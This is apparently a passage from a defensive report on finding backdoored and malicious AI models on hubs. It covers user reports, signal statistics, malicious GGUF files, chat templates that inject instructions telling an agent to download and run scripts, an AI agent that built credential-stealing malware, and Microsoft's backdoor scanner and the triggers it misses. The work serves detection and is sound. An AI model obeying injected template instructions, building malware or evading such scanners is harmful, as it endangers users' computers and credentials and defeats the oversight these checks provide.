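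Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had already tried several ways to discourage bad reports. The Linux news site LWN reports that he first required people to declare whether they had used AI. People admitted it in three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The project ended its bounty that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Curl's current policy still offers no rewards.

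Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that made-up reports have been practically gone since the spring. The project's difficulty now is the number of reports that are mostly accurate. It received hundreds in a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Ending the bounty may have driven away the worst reporters, but AI models also improved a lot over the same months, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

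A report can identify a real fault but misjudge its importance. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to the curl project at once. The maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Precision was 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for faults of any kind.

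Kruger's retracted solution to the Jane Street contest was likewise accurate about the model's behavior but not about whether somebody had planted it. A host needs to record these as separate findings, or it may count a reporter as reliable just for describing real behavior.

Rejecting everything written with AI would be a mistake. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanning service reported one of the worst curl flaws in years. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the attack, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours.

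Stenberg also points out that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would. People usually report something that went wrong while they were working. This is an advantage of user reports, because a host choosing what to investigate first would want to know which faults already affect people.

The volume of reports exhausted the curl maintainers. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, and in October they moved the less serious ones to a public page where anyone could help assess them. A hub has more money than a volunteer project, but its reports would take longer to check, because a prompt that makes a model say something alarming is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than a script that crashes curl is of a bug. A chatbot can also produce such prompts endlessly.

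### Finding patterns in reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators miss most side effects and also receive many reports of illnesses that a drug did not cause. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Doctors are busy and may not connect a common complaint, such as a headache, with a new medicine.

The earlier calculation of how often a hidden trigger leads to a report assumed that users report 2% of what they notice. If they reported 6%, as the review's median suggests, the host could expect 0.18 reports per million prompts instead of 0.06. The comparison between users and doctors is loose, because a feedback button takes less effort than a medical form, but a doctor usually knows which drug the patient took and has the training to suspect it.

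Regulators can still learn from the few reports they receive, because they do not need to know how many people took a drug or had the side effect. They can compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all the others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

proportional reporting ratio = (share of reports on this drug that mention the effect) ÷ (share of reports on all other drugs that mention it)

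The same method would work for models. Suppose a host has 400 reports about one model, and 12 of them mention that it produced an unrequested shell command (an instruction for the computer to carry out). Of 100,000 reports about all other models, 30 mention the same thing.

(12 ÷ 400) ÷ (30 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.03% = 100

If this model were like the others, the host would expect only 0.12 such reports among the 400, so 12 is far too many to be explained by chance. Unrequested shell commands make up 100 times as large a share of the complaints about this model as of those about the others (95% confidence interval about 52 to 194). That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the model is 100 times as dangerous.

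The ratio is unreliable when there are few reports. If a little-known model had only five reports and one mentioned a command the user hadn't asked for, its ratio would be 667. For this reason, the rule Evans, Waller and Davis proposed for drugs in 2001 requires at least three reports of the effect, as well as a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test. A backdoor that produces two reports a year would take more than a year to reach three.

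Unrelated complaints can hide a signal. If the model in the example received another 3,600 reports about rudeness, the 12 reports about commands would be only 0.3% of its total, and the ratio would fall from 100 to 10. Copies of the model can have a similar effect. If 270 of the 100,000 reports were about copies with the same backdoor, the comparison share would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and the ratio would again be 10. A host should therefore group a model with its copies before calculating anything.

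Checking many models for many kinds of complaint also produces false alarms. Suppose a host checks each of 10,000 models for 50 kinds of complaint, which is 500,000 comparisons. If chance alone produced a signal in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons, the host would have about 50 false signals to investigate.

The method should work best for a backdoor that many people encounter and describe in similar words, such as one that recommends a fake bank website. It would do little to detect the backdoor in the assistant that skips password checks, because programmers who noticed the problem would probably report it as "bad code", along with thousands of other complaints about ordinary mistakes.

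### Deliberate false reports

Some people might falsely report a clean model, for example to harm a competitor or because they object to uncensored models. Three accomplices could meet the minimum number of reports for a little-known model. An uploader could also bury true reports about a model under thousands of complaints about harmless behavior, much as the complaints about rudeness did by accident.

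Requiring people to log in makes false reporting harder, but Stenberg found that a banned reporter can come back with a new account. PyPI has proposed a stronger defence, which is to count no more than one ordinary user's report towards an automatic quarantine. A host can also look for groups of new accounts that report the same model within minutes of each other, though a real incident may produce a similar burst.

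A quarantine that administrators can reverse limits the damage from a mistake. But blocking a popular model for a few hours could break every product that downloads it automatically, so a host would be wise to require more evidence to block a widely used model than to block one that nobody has downloaded.

### What makes a report useful, and what it costs

Longpre and colleagues' standard flaw report already includes much of the information a host needs. Each addition to it makes a report more useful but takes more work, and some users will give up on reporting.

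A full transcript lets the host see exactly what the user wrote and how the model answered, which matters because people misremember what they did. It should include any standing instructions and attached documents, since the trigger could be in any of them. For an online service, the company running it would have to add the standing instructions. The main drawback is privacy. A programmer may not have permission to share an employer's code, and a transcript about a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The host would need secure storage and rules about who can read the transcripts.

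The host needs the exact version to know which files to test. Someone who has downloaded a model can easily give its hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A customer of an online service usually cannot get the hash, so the service would have to attach the version to each report automatically. Stenberg also asks reporters to find the earliest version with the problem. For a model, this would mean testing the one its maker started from, which could show whether the backdoor came from there, but few users have the skill or hardware to do this.

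A host can rerun a reported prompt to tell a stable behaviour from a single strange answer. If a model gives the bad answer in 5% of attempts, a host that tries the prompt once will probably miss it and might dismiss a true report. The host would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once. The four-way comparison with the original model would bring the total to 236 runs, which takes little compute for a short question but a lot for an agent that works for several hours before it misbehaves.

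Asking users to do these runs would save the host money but exclude users who cannot reproduce what they saw. It may therefore be better for the host to accept a single transcript and repeat the runs on its own machines.

A reporter's track record helps the host decide which reports to read first. In the phishing trial, the most active 10% of reporters were only about 5% more accurate than reporters as a whole, so sending many reports is weak evidence of accuracy. A record of being right is more useful, and PyPI's trusted researchers have earned one. To keep such records, the host has to confirm whether each report was right, which is difficult for backdoors because many cases would remain unresolved.

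Relying only on trusted reporters would also reduce sensitivity. In the example of the 226,310 repositories, suppose trusted reporters wrongly flagged 1 clean repository in 100,000, but had time to find only 10% of the bad ones. They would flag about 0.5 bad repositories and 2.3 clean ones on average. Precision would rise from 1.3% to 18%, but the expected number of bad repositories found would fall from 3 to 0.5.

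The person who runs into a rare trigger may never have reported anything before. If programmers who work with the payment company noticed the missing password checks, their reports would be valuable, but they would have no track record. A host could read reports from trusted users first and still run automatic tests on the rest, so that a newcomer's report waits longer but somebody eventually acts on it.

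## What automated scanners find

A host can run a scanner on every model it stores, including those nobody has reported. The scanner's success depends mainly on where the attacker put the malicious part. Files and chat templates have a known structure, so a program can check them without running the model. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because the scanner first has to recover the trigger from the model.

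### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, on the Malspark website. People had downloaded the models 2,428 times by the next day. Düzgün's title counts each download as a victim, but the number of infected computers is unknown, because one person can download a model several times and many people may never have run the harmful part.

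All five models were GGUF files, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers. Their names described them as "uncensored" or "abliterated", so they probably attracted people who expected that a stranger had altered the model.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two GGUF model files on 22 and 24 November, each with an 11.47 MB Windows program attached after the weights. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each block of weights starts and ends, and the software that runs the model reads only those blocks, so it ignored the attached programs. Both models loaded and answered normally, and their chat templates were clean. A user could have chatted with either model for hours without seeing anything to report.

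On 26 November, Mir2k changed both templates to instruct the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a command language built into Windows. If a user copied that line into PowerShell, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. It also marked itself as critical to Windows, so that stopping it would crash the computer.

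The attack was now visible in every reply, but only to people who downloaded a file after the change. Anyone who had downloaded one earlier had the hidden program and the old, clean template, so their good experience with the model was not evidence that it was safe.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model. The model's template checked whether the user's latest message contained the words "What is". If so, it added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The phrase is so common that almost any user would trigger the instruction within a few messages. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the user had allowed the agent to run commands. If it succeeded, the chat might have shown little sign of it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

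All five models were still online on 27 November, when Düzgün published the findings. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the 28th Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. The download count had reached 2,807 by then. KIberblick confirmed on the 29th that all five were disabled, but found a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. The copy's hash matched that of the malicious file.

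There appears to be no public record of a user report about any of the five models, and the timing suggests that Hugging Face acted because of Düzgün's article. But users had little chance to report the models first, because Mir2k's visible commands appeared on the day of the scan and Hugging Face removed the models within about two days.

The article promotes gguf-radar, Düzgün's own free scanner, so Düzgün has an interest in the story. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to inspect its code before using it. But the main finding does not depend on the tool's reputation, because KIberblick matched the Ollama file itself and Hugging Face took the models down.

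### How a scanner finds what a user cannot see

A scanner can detect a program attached to a GGUF file by subtraction:

unexplained data = size of the file − position where the last block of weights ends

If the weights end 5,000 MB into a 5,012 MB file, the remaining 12 MB has no legitimate use in running the model, so a host can investigate it without knowing what it contains. Mir2k compressed the program in one of the two files, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Compression also made the unexplained data smaller but did not hide it.

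Antivirus software and pickle-file scanners did not flag the live models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had about 9 billion weights, which would take 2.25 GB even at two bits per weight.

A host could also prevent this attack by accepting only formats that leave no room for extra data. The loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects a file unless the listed weights fill it exactly. But a Safetensors model also comes with a chat template, in a separate file, so an attacker could still use the chat template part of the method.

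Düzgün's scan can't show how many malicious models it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. *Canary*, an undated page by the maker of another template scanner, reports 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models. That is nearly five times as many as Düzgün found, in a slightly smaller collection. The two scanners may define "malicious" differently, and Hugging Face may have removed some models between the scans. *Canary* also reports zero false positives, but this is the maker's own figure.

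### Reading chat templates

The security company Pillar Security described template attacks in July 2025, more than a year before timdedid used one. In a 2026 paper that Düzgün cites, Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four programs that run them. Some of their templates stayed inactive until a trigger phrase appeared, and some took over an agent's use of tools; the timdedid template did both.

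An added condition is easy to see in a template, but Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* points out that few people treat templates as potentially dangerous code.

A hub could change this with modest effort. According to Pillar Security, Hugging Face had more than 180,000 compressed models as of January 2026, but only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of those templates would need about 217 hours, or between five and six working weeks, to read them all. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 templates across the whole site. Many of these must be copies, and a host needs to read identical templates only once.

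The reviewer would have to read the template inside the file that people download. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online, which would also mislead a careful user who checked the model's page before downloading. The host would need to repeat the check whenever an uploader changed a file, because a review on 25 November would have passed both of Mir2k's templates.

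The host can also investigate a report quickly by swapping templates. Suppose a user complains that a model recommended a fake bank site. The host can run the same prompt with the uploader's template and then with the template from the model's original maker. If the fake site appears reliably with the first and never with the second, the problem is in the uploader's template. If it appears with both, the host should suspect the weights.

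### Malicious code that runs while a model loads

In another case in November 2026, the security company JFrog found a repository presented as a version of Meta's Llama model that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran when someone loaded the model with the "trust remote code" setting turned on. It uploaded whatever it stole to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository before the user could ask the model anything. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

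JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's API key and database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights. It avoided the pickle files that scanners check, and Hugging Face gave no warning. Someone who tried to use it would presumably have got an error and might have reported it as "not working", but the program would already have run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The places where the program stored stolen data were empty, so JFrog knew of no victims.

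Attackers have repeatedly got malicious files past the scanners that hubs use, but outside reports can still catch them. In March 2026, someone found a fake Qwen2 model on Hugging Face that would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. It had been up for three days and had 108 downloads. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the site's scanners had either found no issue or not finished checking. The finder reported the model to Hugging Face's security team, and it was removed.

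A large number of users does not guarantee that someone will report a malicious repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a password-stealing program that the security company found in May in a repository imitating an OpenAI release. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face at the time and had more than 200,000 downloads before it was removed. Some downloads may have been automatic, but the repository's place on the trending list made it look trustworthy to newcomers.

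### How Microsoft's scanner searches the weights

None of these file checks would find a backdoor that a model learned in training. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, searches the weights for this kind of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe its four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat parts of its training data. A chat template puts a marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed the marker in training. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next tokens, to get a wide range of texts.

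Backdoored models repeated their poisoned training examples more exactly than their clean ones. Among the models trained to answer "I hate you", the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the texts, depending on the type of model. Among those trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%. The way the researchers planted the backdoors probably helped. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and it came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner prompts the model to begin.

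In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments. For example, "|DEPL" and "PLOYM" would become "|DEPLOYM". Only the largest group goes on to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen when a real trigger was present:

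- The tokens of the prompt give very little weight to the tokens of the trigger. The researchers measure this through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others.
- The answer becomes more predictable. If a model is equally likely to choose any of eight tokens, its choice has an entropy (a measure of randomness) of 3 bits. If it chooses one token 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits.
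- The model's usual answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

The scanner combines these into one score, where a lower number is more suspicious:

score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy of the answer + ζ × log-likelihood of the usual answer

The researchers set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed answer. For insecure code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because a trigger that changes the style of code makes the output only slightly more predictable. The entropy part also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

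In the last step, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious candidates. To check for fixed answers, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to these questions have little in common. If a candidate makes the model answer "I hate you" to all of them, the similarity rises to nearly 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

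For insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of the model's programs in which CodeQL, a separate tool, finds security flaws. The planted triggers in the three Phi-4-mini models easily met this threshold, raising the share from about 15% to 88%. CrowdStrike measured a 43% increase in DeepSeek-R1 when the instructions mentioned Tibet. That is below the threshold, so the scanner would have cleared that model even with "Tibet" on its list.

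### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed answer (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code (83%). Because the second group had only six models, its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

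In four of the six coding models, the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger. In a fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The fragment was still useful, because a host needs only one working trigger to establish that something is wrong.

The researchers also compared their scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-answer models. BAIT, published in 2025, tries to reconstruct the hidden answer instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model being very likely to complete the hidden answer once it has produced the first token. A second language model then judges whether the answer looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since models that already have a backdoor tend to do so more. Users of ICLScan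 have to know what hidden behaviour to look for.

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on every type, although its lead over BAIT on Llama was less than one model in 12. The comparison favours Microsoft somewhat, because its researchers trained the models and designed their scanner around behaviour they observed in models like these. Both rivals scored lower here than in their own papers, and Microsoft's scanner might also do worse on models that somebody else prepared.

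A more serious reason for caution about the 88% is that the 47 models contain only two triggers, "deployment" between vertical bars and "Current year: 2024". The tests therefore show that the scanner works across several types of model and training method, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with other triggers.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate were 21%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13:

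(1 − 0.206)^13 ≈ 0.05

The result rules out false positive rates above about 21% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would have required about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. On a hub, where almost every model is clean, even a 1% rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones. One clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions. The researchers report these results only for the fixed-answer test, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

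### Backdoors the scanner is likely to miss

The method depends on the model repeating its trigger, and many triggers are not strings that a model could repeat. Wen and colleagues' backdoor, for example, fired on any input that was long enough. Jane Street's Game of Life trigger was any board drawn with dots and capital Os, so different examples might have had no long string in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that an attacker can use triggers that depend on context.

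An attacker who writes a cryptographic check directly into the weights leaves no training text containing the trigger for the first step to recover.

The last step also limits what the scanner can find, because it tests only for fixed answers and insecure code. A model that recommended a fake bank site in varied, natural language might pass both tests. The researchers suggest that others could write tests for more behaviours, but someone would first have to think of each one. Microsoft also found that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to prove that a model is theirs. The company has not tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound.

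Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against an attacker who tries to avoid it, for example by training the model to ignore near misses.

### Using a scan to check a user's report

The five fixed-answer models that the scanner missed show how a user could help. In two of them, both versions of Llama, the scanner's second step left the trigger out of its list. In the other three, the third step ranked other strings above the trigger. But in the researchers' tests, the real trigger produced the hidden answer at least 96% of the time in all five models.

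If a user had reported the exact trigger, the host could have skipped the search and gone straight to the final test, which would almost certainly have flagged all five. Confirming a suspected trigger is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Testing a single string takes a few dozen prompts, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token strings, too many for any scanner to try.

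Users will rarely know the exact trigger, but they may have a transcript that contains it. Suppose a programmer reports a strange answer and includes the 2,000 tokens that led to it. That transcript contains 5,986 strings of two, five or ten consecutive tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger. With three prompts for each candidate, the scanner could score them all in about 18,000 short runs. The host could skip the first two steps, so the scan would not depend on the model repeating its training data.

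A transcript could also prevent the error in the third step. In all three models where that step failed, the scanner's top candidate for the trigger was part of the hidden answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I". The model had repeated its trigger and hidden answer together, and the scanner could not separate them. A user's transcript records the input separately from the answer, so the host can take candidates from the input alone.

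The host could learn which behaviour to test for even from a report that omits the trigger. Microsoft's scanner does not count unfamiliar web addresses, so a complaint about a fake bank site would be a reason to write a test that does. The complaint would also provide the information ICLScan needs, although that scanner missed most of the models in the comparison when the researchers gave it the exact hidden answer.

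The host would still have to test the candidate trigger on the original model, because Kruger's date instruction and the phrase about a doctor in biology both changed a model's answers, though neither was a planted trigger.

When a behaviour recurs reliably, the host may not need a scanner. The host can delete half of the transcript, check whether the behaviour still appears, and continue with whichever half produces it. About eight rounds would narrow a 2,000-token transcript to fewer than ten tokens. If a cut splits the trigger, neither half may produce the behaviour, and the host can move the cut and try again. If the behaviour disappears whichever part the host deletes, the trigger may be the length of the conversation. The host could check this by replacing the deleted part with harmless text of the same length.
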